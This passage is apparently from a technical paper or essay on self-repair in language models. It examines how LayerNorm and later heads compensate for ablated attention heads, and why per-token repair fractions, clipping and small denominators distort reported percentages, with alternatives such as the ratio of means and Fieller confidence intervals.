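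Rushing and Nanda picked the four heads by hand, so the plots show that this much scatter is possible, but not how common it is. The scatter is still a good reason to distrust a head's average. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on every token. On half the tokens nothing compensates and $T$ is 0.5, while on the other half later components restore 1.0 and $T$ is −0.5. The average total effect is zero and average repair is 100%, yet removing the head changes the logit by 0.5 on every token. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the model can do without this head. Averaging the absolute value of $T$, which gives 0.5 here, avoids this mistake.

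### When removing a helpful head raises the score

On some tokens, the repair that Rushing and Nanda measured was larger than a helpful head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. They describe this as improved model performance, but a higher centred logit does not always mean a better prediction, because a change in the normalization scale also raises other tokens' logits.

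For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and its closest competitor has 9. A head contributes 0.1 to the correct token and nothing to the competitor. Removing the head lowers the correct token's logit to 9.9, but it also shrinks the normalization scale, which multiplies both logits by 1.02 and gives 10.098 and 9.18. The correct token's logit has risen by about 0.1, which counts as over-repair, but its lead over the competitor has fallen from 1 to 0.918. Something like this may have happened in Pythia-160M, where only normalization could have responded to zero-ablating a last-layer head, and the ablation raised the correct token's logit even on tokens where the head had a positive direct effect.

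Gupta and colleagues found over-repair in the correct name's logit minus the other name's, a score that is less sensitive to this problem. In six Pythia models, they zeroed enough name-retrieving heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, averaged over 2,000 prompts.

| Model | $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | $R/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.864 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 1.021 | 128% |
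| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.783 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 0.412 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.268 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 0.270 | 32% |

Removing heads that supported the correct name made the three smallest models favour it slightly more, although the total effect for Pythia-1.4B is so close to zero that it could equally be called full repair. Pythia-1B has the most over-repair here, but Rushing and Nanda found only partial repair in the same model on ordinary text. The narrow task may explain the difference, but so may the method, since Gupta and colleagues removed several heads at once and replaced their outputs with zeros.

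They then tested where the over-repair in Pythia-1B came from by freezing some later heads. With the main backup head frozen, the ablation still raised the correct name's lead by 0.125 logits. When they also froze two heads that normally suppress the predicted name, the ablation lowered the lead by 0.815 logits, slightly more than the direct effect. Most of the over-repair therefore depended on the suppressing heads, which push the name down less when the signal for it is weaker.

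### Whether partial repair matters for circuit analysis

Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair on ordinary text is "imperfect" and "noisy". They doubt that it has a single clear mechanism or follows simple rules. Self-repair also makes it less clear what it means for a head to be "important". If a head has a large direct effect but later components fully compensate for its removal, one could call the head irrelevant, or important but backed up.

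Self-repair is a problem for circuit analysis, which tries to find the small set of components that carries out a task, usually by ablating components and keeping those whose removal matters. But Rushing and Nanda think partial repair does limited harm, because circuit analysis only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter far more than the rest. If a researcher keeps every head with a total effect above 0.2 logits, a head with a direct effect of 3 logits stays in the circuit even after 70% repair, which leaves it a total effect of 0.9 logits.

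The argument is weaker for heads near the cutoff. With 70% repair, a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits has a total effect of 0.15 and falls below the cutoff, while an unrepaired head with a direct effect of 0.25 stays above it. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components may fall on the wrong side of the cutoff when repair differs between them. They also warn that repair can be complete or excessive on some narrow sets of prompts, or with some tools.

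The warning about narrow prompts is serious because circuit analysis usually studies a narrow task. Partial repair on The Pile is weak evidence that repair is also partial on the name task, where removing a set of helpful heads from Pythia-1B raised the average score. A researcher who judged that set only by its total effect would conclude that it did not help.

Heavy tails do not help find backup heads either, because a backup head that is inactive in the intact model has a total effect of about zero, just like an irrelevant head. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to find eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small on the name task. When they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 60% of the time (chance is 50%). When they first removed the three main name-supplying heads and ranked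 the others by how much their ablation effects had grown, the figure rose to 94%. However, this method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and ablating heads one at a time may not find them if the model repairs their loss well enough.

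## Percentages and near-zero direct effects in the LayerNorm measurements

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. To get this figure, they had to exclude 98% of tokens and cap the values on the rest, because most direct effects are close to zero and dividing by them gave averages they couldn't interpret. Any repair fraction calculated token by token has this problem, which is easiest to see with normalization because the amount of repair follows from a short formula.

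### Repair with no later component

Take a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only the final normalization, with its scale $\sigma$, can respond to an ablation. Ablating the head lowers its contribution to the correct token's logit by $D$, measured at the clean scale. If the scale stayed the same, the new logit would be $s_{\text{clean}} - D$. But the ablated residual stream has a scale of its own, $\sigma'$, and the model divides by that instead:

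$$s_{\text{free}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,(s_{\text{clean}} - D).$$

Subtracting $s_{\text{clean}}$ from both sides, and writing $\Delta\text{DE}$ for the change in the head's direct effect (which is $-D$), gives the equation that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) s_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The $s_{\text{clean}}$ term is the effect of rescaling the logit that was already there. The other term is the head's lost contribution, also rescaled. The repair difference is then the formula given earlier for Chinchilla with a compensatory effect of zero:

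$$R = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)(s_{\text{clean}} - D).$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the ablation shrinks the LayerNorm scale from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, with $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. Rescaling the existing logit adds $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ logits. If the head had a direct effect of 0.5, removing it subtracts $1.02 \times 0.5 = 0.51$ logits, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The repair difference is 0.19 logits, although no other component has changed its output.

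Rushing and Nanda use the same ratio in an example with two tokens whose logits are 10 apart. Normalization then returns 0.2 logits more to one token than to the other. They consider this significant because a direct effect above 1 is large for a head, and few heads reach 4. If the logits were 1 apart, the difference would be 0.02.

### Why ablation usually shrinks the scale

The formula gives repair only if $\sigma$ is larger than $\sigma'$ (and the logit is positive). The scale is proportional to the length of the residual stream, once the average of its entries has been subtracted. Let $c$ be the head's output and $b$ the sum of everything else. Zero ablation reduces the squared length by

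$$\|b + c\|^2 - \|b\|^2 = 2\,b \cdot c + \|c\|^2.$$

This is positive unless $c$ points fairly strongly against $b$, so zero ablation nearly always shrinks the scale. Resample ablation puts another vector $\tilde c$ in place of $c$, and the reduction becomes

$$2\,b \cdot (c - \tilde c) + \|c\|^2 - \|\tilde c\|^2.$$

If the two outputs are about equally long, the scale shrinks only when the original output is more aligned with the rest of the residual stream than the replacement is. Rushing and Nanda expect this to be common because the outputs of different components are often correlated. They expect it especially on tokens where the head has a high direct effect.

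The LayerNorm measurements come from ablating L11H2, a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on a million tokens of The Pile and keeping the 2% with the highest direct effect. The ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ was above one on 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. One would expect this order from the algebra, because a mean output is usually shorter than a typical output.

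These percentages are based on token counts, so a ratio of 1.0001 counts as much as a ratio of 1.05. Rushing and Nanda also chose the head because it demonstrates the effect well. They report that ablating another last-layer head in the same model can shorten the residual stream by around 5%. This gives a ratio of about 1.05, which adds half a logit to a logit of 10. The type of ablation matters more for some heads than for others. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the two alternatives for one last-layer head, but all three had similar effects for another.

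### A numerator that does not shrink with the direct effect

The direct effect depends only on how far the head's output extends along the correct token's unembedding direction, while the LayerNorm scale depends on how the output changes the length of the whole residual stream. A head that strongly promotes another token, or writes information unrelated to the next token, can therefore have a near-zero direct effect on the correct token and still change the scale.

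Here is the example again, with a logit of 10 and a ratio of 1.02, for heads with different direct effects.

| $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | $R/D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.840 | 0.160 | 8% |
| 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.190 | 38% |
| 0.10 | −0.098 | 0.198 | 198% |
| 0.01 | −0.190 | 0.200 | 1,998% |
| −0.01 | −0.210 | 0.200 | −2,002% |

The repair difference is close to 0.2 in every row, but the fraction goes from 8% to almost 2,000% and then changes sign, even though the last two heads have almost the same effect on the model. An average of the fractions over many tokens would depend mostly on rows like the last two, where the head hardly mattered, and on whether slightly more of them had positive or negative direct effects.

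A last-layer head with a positive direct effect appears over-repaired whenever $D$ is below $s_{\text{clean}}(1 - \sigma'/\sigma)$, which is about 0.196 here.

In practice the ratio varies between heads, and a head that writes almost nothing changes neither the logit nor the scale. But the fraction stays reasonable only if the change in scale shrinks at least as fast as the direct effect, and nothing in the model ensures that.

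### How the 30% was calculated

Rushing and Nanda ablated a head, froze every later component and let only the normalization scale change. This recovered a significant part of the logit compared with freezing the scale too, although they had expected nearly all repair to come from attention heads and MLP layers.

To measure the size of the effect across models, they took $N$, the part of each token's repair difference that changes in later heads and MLP layers did not explain, and divided it by the head's direct effect on the same token. $N$ includes the rescaling of both the original logit and the later components' responses.

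Rushing and Nanda first averaged these fractions over all tokens, but the values were too extreme to be useful. So for each head, they kept only the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest, and they clipped each token's fraction to between 0 and 100%. The averages for most models were then around 30% in many layers. They say that these changes had an important influence on the result, but they don't show an average with only one of the changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

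The paper describes the 30% in two ways that aren't equivalent. The calculation divides by the direct effect, $D$, so the figure is 30% of $D$. Elsewhere, the paper describes normalization as explaining up to around 30% of the self-repair, which would be 30% of $R$. If a head had a direct effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.2, and normalization supplied 0.15 of the 0.3 logits of repair, normalization would have restored 30% of the direct effect but accounted for half of the repair.

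### What clipping does to an average

Rushing and Nanda warn that because of the clipping, their result could partly mean that "in 30% of cases" the normalization repair is larger than the direct effect. A clipped fraction of 100% means only that $N$ was at least as large as $D$. If that happens on three tokens out of ten and $N$ is zero or negative on the other seven, the clipped average is 30%, the same as if normalization restored exactly 30% of the direct effect on all ten.

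Clipping can lower or raise the average. To show this separately from the problem of small denominators, suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on each of four tokens.

- If normalization returns 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 logits, the fractions are 20%, 20%, 20% and 180%, with an average of 60%. Clipping reduces the last one to 100% and the average to 40%.
- If it returns 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3 logits, the fractions are 60%, 20%, −20% and −60%, with an average of zero. Clipping sets the two negative values to zero and the average rises to 20%.

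The upward bias is more worrying because it can make noise look like repair. If the fractions were spread evenly between −100% and 100%, normalization would have no average effect, but the clipped average would be 25%. With a wider spread, it would rise towards 50%. A clipped average of 30% is therefore not, by itself, evidence that normalization restores anything.

There is other evidence that LayerNorm contributes to self-repair. For L11H2, the scale shrank on more than 90% of tokens, far more than symmetric noise would produce, and the frozen runs recovered part of the logit through the scale alone. The 30% figure doesn't establish the size of the effect. Rushing and Nanda likewise treat it as a "directional metric" that indicates the effect exists.

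Filtering by rank can still leave small denominators. If a head's highest direct effects are 0.05 logits, a rescaling that returns 0.2 logits gives 400% on those tokens, which clipping reduces to 100%. Heads that do little for the correct token can therefore raise a layer's average, which could be near 30% even if few heads in the layer have large direct effects. Filtering also changes the numerator, because removing the head should shrink the scale most on the tokens where its direct effect is highest.

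### Other denominators

The table compares clipping with four other ways to handle small direct effects. It uses the four heads with positive direct effects from the earlier example, but treats their values as coming from four tokens for one head. The amounts returned are still 0.160, 0.190, 0.198 and 0.200 logits.

| Method | $D = 2$ | $D = 0.5$ | $D = 0.1$ | $D = 0.01$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
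| Divide by $D$ | 8% | 38% | 198% | 1,998% | 561% |
| Divide by $D$, then clip | 8% | 38% | 100% | 100% | 62% |
| Divide by $D$ if it is at least 0.5 | 8% | 38% | – | – | 23% |
| Divide by $D + 0.1$ | 8% | 32% | 99% | 182% | 80% |
| Divide by the clean logit | 1.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Divide by the average $D$ (0.65) | 25% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 29% |

**A minimum direct effect** is the easiest filter to interpret. The 23% is the average repair on tokens where the head contributes at least 0.5 logits. Unlike a rank-based cutoff, this one means the same thing for every head and model that uses the same score. Some heads will have no qualifying tokens, which is reasonable if they have nothing substantial to repair. However, the result depends on the cutoff. Lowering the minimum to 0.1 raises the average from 23% to 81%, so a researcher should report several cutoffs.

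**Adding a constant to the denominator** keeps every token but makes all the fractions too small. A direct effect of 0.1 that later components fully restore would count as 50% repair if the constant were also 0.1. The choice of constant matters as much as the choice of cutoff, since a constant of 0.5 would lower the average in the table from 80% to 24%. Harmful heads need separate treatment, because a direct effect of −0.1 and a constant of 0.1 would make the denominator zero.

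**Dividing by the clean logit** suits normalization because the result is close to the change in scale, here 2%. It measures how much the repair matters to the prediction, but not how much of the loss the model made up. Fully repairing a 0.1-logit loss would count as only 1% if the clean logit were 10. The percentage is also unreliable when the clean logit is close to zero, which can happen when the model doesn't expect the correct token. Gupta and colleagues use this kind of percentage in their graphs. It is safe there because they divide averages, and the correct name leads the other by 4 to 5 logits on average in all six Pythia models.

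Dividing by the head's average direct effect gives every token the same denominator, so a single token can't dominate. The average of these values is the average repair divided by the average direct effect, which is how Gupta and colleagues calculate fractional repair (the next section compares it with other averages). But a token's value is no longer the share of that token's loss that was repaired, and the method fails if the head's average direct effect is near zero, as it is for most heads on unfiltered text.

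Another option is to compare repair in logits, without dividing. Gupta and colleagues could do this because they compared models at the same direct loss of 0.5 logits.

A ratio can still be useful for ranking, which depends only on the order of the values and not on how extreme they are. To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured each head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, and tried dividing the second by the first as well as subtracting. The probability that a backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head (the AUC) was 0.984 with the ratio and 0.941 with the difference. All eight known backups were in the top 20 by ratio, compared with about six by difference. They still kept the difference, partly because dividing by near-zero effects is unstable, and the gap in AUC was not statistically significant ($p = 0.064$).

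### How large the normalization effect was in later studies

The closest comparison to the 30% comes from the six Pythia models in which Gupta and colleagues zeroed name-retrieving heads. They calculated a normalization term in nearly the same way, as the remainder not explained by the changes in individual components at the clean scale. The table compares this term with the average direct effect and the average repair.

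| Model | $D$ | $N$ | $N/D$ | $N/R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.120 | 15% | 14% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 0.045 | 6% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.028 | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.065 | 7% | 16% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.009 | 1% | 3% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.049 | 6% | 18% |

Normalization restored 1% to 15% of the direct effect across the models, well below 30%. The percentage also depends on the denominator. In Pythia-12B, the normalization term is 6% of the direct effect but 18% of the repair, because total repair was small.

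The choice of score probably explains part of the gap from 30%. The normalization term is proportional to the score that the model rescales, which in this experiment is the correct name's lead over the other name, about 4.3 logits in Pythia-410M. At that size, 0.12 logits corresponds to a ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ of about 1.03. The same ratio would restore more logits on a confident token with a centred logit of 10. Averaging also matters, because it prevents any single prompt with a tiny direct effect from counting as 100%. The type of ablation is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because zero ablation tends to shrink the scale more than the resample ablation that Rushing and Nanda used.

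Ahmad and colleagues report a much smaller percentage, but of a different quantity. They disturbed one or two neurons that carry a model's judgement of whether a statement is true, and measured how a later neuron's contribution changed. They estimated that normalization could explain at most 4.5% of that change, by multiplying the later neuron's original contribution by the proportional change in scale. They tested one later neuron in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model.

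The 4.5% comes from a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that originally lowered the model's true-minus-false margin by 2.86 on true statements. At the strongest disturbance, its contribution had risen by 6.94. The scale had also grown, which multiplied all contributions by 0.890. This rescaling moved the original −2.86 about 0.315 closer to zero, which is 4.5% of the 6.94 rise. In half of the 12 listed cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change.

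They also give an argument that doesn't rely on a percentage. Rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn a neuron that opposes the correct verdict into one that supports it. All three neurons made that switch, so normalization can't be the main explanation in their case, though this doesn't conflict with the 30% figure.

Rushing and Nanda count the rescaling of the entire logit, while Ahmad and colleagues count only the rescaling of one neuron's contribution. In Llama-3-8B, the mildest disturbance they checked gave a ratio of 1.023 on true statements, about the same as in the worked example. That ratio would add back 0.23 logits on a logit of 10, but it changed the later neuron's contribution of −0.04 by only 0.001.

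The denominators and the interventions also differ. One group divided by the ablated head's direct effect, and the other by the change in a later neuron. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the earlier signal with the signal for the opposite answer, sometimes at several times its normal strength, rather than deleting it. This replacement can lengthen the residual stream. They say their check does not apply to ablations that delete a component, where they accept that normalization contributes to repair.

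Researchers who want to exclude the effect of normalization can hold the scale fixed instead of expressing that effect as a percentage. Rushing and Nanda suggest this for ablation experiments. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) applies the same idea to methods that estimate a component's importance from gradients. It treats the scale as a constant because ordinary gradients include the rescaling of all the other components, which makes the component look less important than it is.

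Gong and colleagues fixed the scale of every normalization layer in GPT-2 small, not just the last, and repeated their search for backup heads. The search's AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983. The backup heads kept 81% of the growth in their ablation effects, while the average growth for other heads fell from about zero to clearly negative. Changes in scale had apparently been making unrelated heads look more like backups.

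The growth is a difference between squared changes in the whole output distribution when a backup head is removed, not a measure of how much of the correct token's logit the model recovered. The missing 19% is therefore not normalization's share of repair and shouldn't be compared with the 30%. The AUC is even less like a repair fraction, because it depends only on the order of the heads. It would rise if normalization had added a little misleading growth to many unrelated heads, whether or not it restored much of what the main heads had contributed.

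## One head on five prompts, averaged in six ways

Fixing the normalization scale removes one source of extreme percentages, but later heads and MLP layers can also produce them. To summarize a head with a single number, a researcher must decide how much weight to give prompts where the head hardly matters.

Here is an invented head on five prompts, with all effects in logits.

| Prompt | $D$ | $T$ | $R$ | $R/D$ |
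|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.05 | −0.06 | 6 |

On prompts 1 to 3 the head helps, and later components restore part of the loss from removing it. On prompt 4 later components make a small loss larger. On prompt 5 the head slightly lowers the score, so removing it should raise the score by 0.01, but later components make the score fall by 0.05 instead. There was no loss to repair, yet the fraction is 6, ten times the fraction on prompt 1, because $R$ and $D$ are both negative.

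The middle column below summarizes these five prompts in six ways. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with $D$ on prompt 5 changed from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ and $T$ unchanged.

| Summary | Repair | Repair with $D = 0.01$ on prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the fractions | 106% | −94% |
| Median of the fractions | 50% | 20% |
| Mean after clipping to 0–100% | 46% | 26% |
| Mean over prompts with $D$ of at least 0.5 | 43% | 43% |
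| Mean $R$ divided by mean $D$ | 43% | 43% |
| Slope of $R$ on $D$ through the origin | 56% | 56% |

A change of 0.02 logits on one prompt moves the mean of the fractions from more than full repair to severe breakage. Medians and clipping, the usual remedies for extreme values, protect against a value's size but not its sign. When the fraction on prompt 5 goes from 6 to −4, it moves from the top of the ranking to the bottom, which takes the median from 50% to 20%. Clipping turns the same change into a drop from 100% to 0%. A larger sample would not reduce the problem if a fifth of its prompts were like prompt 5.

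### The weight on each prompt

Write $f_i = R_i/D_i$ for the fraction on prompt $i$. Since $R_i = D_i f_i$, the ratio of means is

$$\frac{\sum R_i}{\sum D_i} = \frac{\sum D_i f_i}{\sum D_i},$$

and the least-squares slope through the origin is

$$\frac{\sum D_i R_i}{\sum D_i^2} = \frac{\sum D_i^2 f_i}{\sum D_i^2}.$$

So the ratio of means and the slope are both weighted averages of the same five fractions. The ratio of means weights each fraction by $D$, the slope weights it by $D^2$, and the plain mean weights all five equally.

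| Prompt | $R/D$ | Weight in the mean of fractions | Weight in the ratio of means | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20% | 55.7% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 20% | 27.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 20% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
| 4 | −2 | 20% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | −0.3% | 0.0% |

Prompt 5 adds 1.2 to the mean of the fractions, which is more than the mean itself. It has almost no weight in the slope, where prompt 1 has three quarters of the weight, so the slope is close to 0.6.

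If later components restored the same share on every prompt, all three averages would agree. The slope is higher than the ratio of means here because the repaired share rises with $D$. In the four-token normalization example from the previous section, the share falls as $D$ grows, so the slope through the origin would be only 10%, compared with a ratio of means of 29%. When the two figures differ, repair isn't proportional to the direct effect, and no single percentage describes the head.

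Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide to the statistics of ratios for psychologists and neuroscientists, recommends checking that the straight line relating two quantities passes through the origin before calculating their ratio. If it doesn't, the ratio depends on where along the line the data lie. Franz's example is a medical standard that divides the volume of blood the heart pumps per beat by body weight. The volume rises with weight along a line with a positive intercept, so light people score above the average ratio and heavy people below it, even if all of them are healthy.

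The same could happen with heads. An ordinary regression on the five prompts gives $R \approx -0.18 + 0.68D$. Suppose two heads follow this line exactly, but one usually has a direct effect of 2 logits and the other 0.5. Their repair fractions would be about 59% and 32%, even though later components respond to both by the same rule.

### Which question each average answers

**The ratio of means** is the total self-repair divided by the total direct effect. Over these prompts the head contributed 3.59 logits directly, and later components restored 1.54 of them, or 43%. A prompt where the head contributes 2 logits counts four times as much as one where it contributes 0.5, which is appropriate if the aim is to measure the head's overall contribution.

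**The mean above a cutoff** is the average share restored across prompts where the head matters, with each prompt counted equally. It is also 43% here, but the two figures can differ. The median above the same cutoff describes a typical prompt of this kind, and here it is 50%.

**The slope through the origin** is the single percentage of the direct effect $D$ that predicts the repair in logits with the smallest squared error. It is suitable when repair is proportional to $D$, but one prompt with a very large direct effect can determine the result.

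The mean of all the fractions would give the expected share restored on a random prompt, however small the head's direct effect there, but it is meaningful only if every direct effect is positive and well away from zero. The published 30% for normalization is a clipped mean, which doesn't correspond to any natural question.

The choice also depends on how the points scatter around the line $R = \beta D$. Franz shows that the ordinary slope is right if the scatter is equally wide at every $D$, while the mean of the fractions is justified if the width grows in proportion to $D$. The ratio of means is the least-squares answer in the intermediate case, where the variance of the scatter, rather than its width, grows in proportion to $D$.

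A plot of $R$ against $D$ shows which of these is closest. The mean of the fractions is right only if the points fan out from the origin. Repair data are unlikely to do this, because normalization and other side effects of an ablation still change the score when $D$ is zero.

### When helpful and harmful prompts cancel

The ratio of means has its own weakness, which the small negative weight on prompt 5 hints at. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on one prompt, where later components restore 60% of the loss, and $-0.9$ on another, where they take back 40% of the gain. The repair differences are 0.60 and −0.36, so

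$$\frac{0.60 - 0.36}{1.0 - 0.9} = \frac{0.24}{0.10} = 240\%.$$

The two prompts have repair fractions of 60% and 40%, but their "average" is 240%. Because the direct effects nearly cancel, the weights are 10 and −9 instead of numbers between 0 and 1.

This is a danger on ordinary text, where the same head can support the correct word on some tokens and oppose it on others. Reporting the two groups separately avoids the problem. Weighting by the absolute value of $D$ also avoids it, and gives $(0.60 + 0.36)/1.9 = 51\%$. So does the slope through the origin, whose squared weights are never negative, and it is also 51%. But neither method fixes the sign problem on prompt 5, where a negative $R$ divided by a negative $D$ looks like repair. They only give such prompts little weight.

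### The same choice in circuit research

Researchers who study circuits face the same decision when they measure faithfulness, the degree to which a small set of components reproduces the whole model's behaviour. On the name task in GPT-2 small, they ablate everything outside the circuit and divide the correct name's remaining lead by its lead in the intact model. The original study averaged both leads over all prompts before dividing, and reported 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that dividing on each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages for the same circuit, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

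Papers disagree about whether such scores reveal a fault in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* treats the variation as a concern, because a circuit could match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider it largely harmless. They found that the worst scores tend to occur on prompts where the model itself shows little of the behaviour, which makes the denominator small. This explains the most extreme values well, but probably not all the variation. In the earlier study, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a handful of tiny denominators can't produce.

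A single prompt can also produce a reassuring score for the wrong reason, as prompt 5 does. *Query Circuits* (2025) tested circuits from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions, scoring answers by the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. In one of its three examples, the model scored 0.17 on the original prompt and 0.39 on a corrupted version that should have been harder, while the circuit scored 0.09. The usual faithfulness formula subtracts the corrupted score from both the circuit's score and the model's original score, then divides the first difference by the second. Both differences were negative here, so the result was 1.32, as if the circuit had outperformed the model, although it scored lower than the model did on either prompt. *Query Circuits* replaced the formula with one based on how far the circuit's score deviates from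 the model's, which gave 0.68.

None of these studies measured self-repair, but a repair fraction also divides one difference between runs by another that may be small or have an unexpected sign.

### Why more prompts may not help

A mean of fractions may not become more precise with more prompts, although averages usually do. Suppose direct effects $D$ are spread evenly between −1 and 1 logits, and later components return 0.2 logits whatever the direct effect is. The fraction, $0.2/D$, is beyond ±10 whenever $D$ is within 0.02 of zero, which happens on about 20 prompts in 1,000. It is beyond ±100 on about two in 1,000, and beyond ±1,000 on about two in 10,000. Values ten times as extreme are only ten times as rare, so a larger sample keeps adding outliers big enough to move the average.

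The fraction has a heavy-tailed distribution. Franz points out that a ratio has no expected value or variance if its denominator follows a normal distribution, because some of that distribution always lies near zero. In the extreme case, the numerator and denominator are independent normal variables that both average zero. Their ratio then follows a Cauchy distribution, and the mean of any number of Cauchy values is as variable as a single value.

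Franz also simulated confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. With 20 observations, intervals around the mean of individual ratios met that standard only if the denominator's standard deviation was below its mean. With 500 observations, the standard deviation had to be below 3% of the mean. The mean of the ratios is biased, and the larger sample's narrower intervals were more likely to miss the true value. Discarding the most extreme quarter of the values made the estimates less variable but did not remove the bias. For the five-prompt head, the standard deviation of $D$ is 114% of its mean, which is above both limits.

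The ratio of means avoids these problems as long as the average $D$ is clearly different from zero.

### An interval for the ratio of means

The statistician Edgar Fieller introduced the standard method in 1940. It tests each candidate value $\rho$ for the repair fraction by calculating $R_i - \rho D_i$ on every prompt. If $\rho$ is the true ratio of means, these values average zero apart from sampling error. Fieller's interval consists of every $\rho$ for which a t-test does not reject an average of zero.

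*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) gives a way to picture this. The average $D$ and average $R$ are the coordinates of a point surrounded by an ellipse of uncertainty. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the point, and the interval's limits are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, where $D$ is zero, the slopes are unbounded, and the interval either splits into two pieces that extend to infinity or covers every possible value.

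This happens with the five prompts. The average $D$ is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.37, so a t-test on so few prompts can't rule out an average of zero. Fieller's method gives a 95% confidence set that contains all repair fractions below 61% or above 125%. The set excludes full repair because testing $\rho = 1$ is the same as testing whether the average total effect differs from zero, and it does. The set still includes zero repair, and even a fraction of −300%.

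A common shortcut, the delta method, replaces the ratio with a linear approximation and gives an interval from 4% to 81%. It assumes that the average $D$ is safely away from zero. Franz cites a theorem by Gleser and Hwang that any method that always returns a finite interval for a ratio can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level.

The problem goes away with enough prompts. If each of the five prompts stood for 20 similar ones, Fieller's interval would run from 36% to 48%, and the delta method would give almost the same interval. Franz's rule of thumb is that the simpler methods are adequate when the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of that average.

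The other common choice is to bootstrap over prompts. The researcher repeatedly resamples the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ratio of means each time. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. This doesn't assume normal distributions, but it fails in the same circumstances as the delta method. About 1% of bootstrap samples from the five prompts would contain only prompts 4 and 5, and the ratios from those samples range from −7.3 to 6. Franz recommends a version by Hwang that bootstraps the test statistic in Fieller's method instead of the ratio, so it can return an unbounded interval when the denominator isn't significantly different from zero.

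What the bootstrap resamples also matters. Gupta and colleagues resampled whole sentence templates, 2,000 times, because their 2,000 test prompts came from only 30 templates and prompts from the same template are not independent evidence. They used the same prompts for every model so that differences between prompts would not look like differences between models. Their intervals describe variation over prompts, not over separately trained copies of a model. A bootstrap also does not cover the choice of ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates the instability a bootstrap measures from sensitivity to the method, which it tests by changing the method.

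A bootstrap can also set the threshold for taking a difference seriously. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. They counted a drop in faithfulness as a failure only if it exceeded the noise estimated by bootstrapping 200 test prompts. Researchers could treat differences in repair between heads the same way.

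Franz warns that reporting a fraction only for heads with finite intervals makes those intervals less reliable, because selecting heads on the same data can push the intervals' true confidence level far below 95%. It's safer to choose the heads on one set of prompts and measure repair on another, as Gupta and colleagues did.

### Average the replacements before dividing

Resample ablation adds a second source of noise, because $D$ and $T$ vary with the replacement output even on the same prompt. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the method needs a reasonably large sample of replacements.

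Suppose one replacement gives $D = 0.9$ and $T = 0.65$, and another gives $D = 0.1$ and $T = -0.15$. Later components restored 0.25 logits both times, but the fractions restored are 28% and 250%, which average 139%. Averaging before dividing gives $D = 0.5$ and $R = 0.25$, or 50%. The 250% arises because the second replacement happened to support the answer almost as well as the original output did, which made $D$ small.

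Both effects should also come from the same replacements. Franz explains that noise in the horizontal variable flattens a regression line. If a researcher estimates $D$ from one set of replacements and $T$ from another, and the noise in $D$ has a quarter of the variance of the true direct effects, the slope of $T$ on $D$ falls from 1 to $1/1.25 = 0.8$ even when nothing responds to the ablation. A researcher who measures repair as one minus the slope would then report 20%. The ratio of means does not have this bias, because noise that averages zero does not change either mean.

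### The proportion mediated

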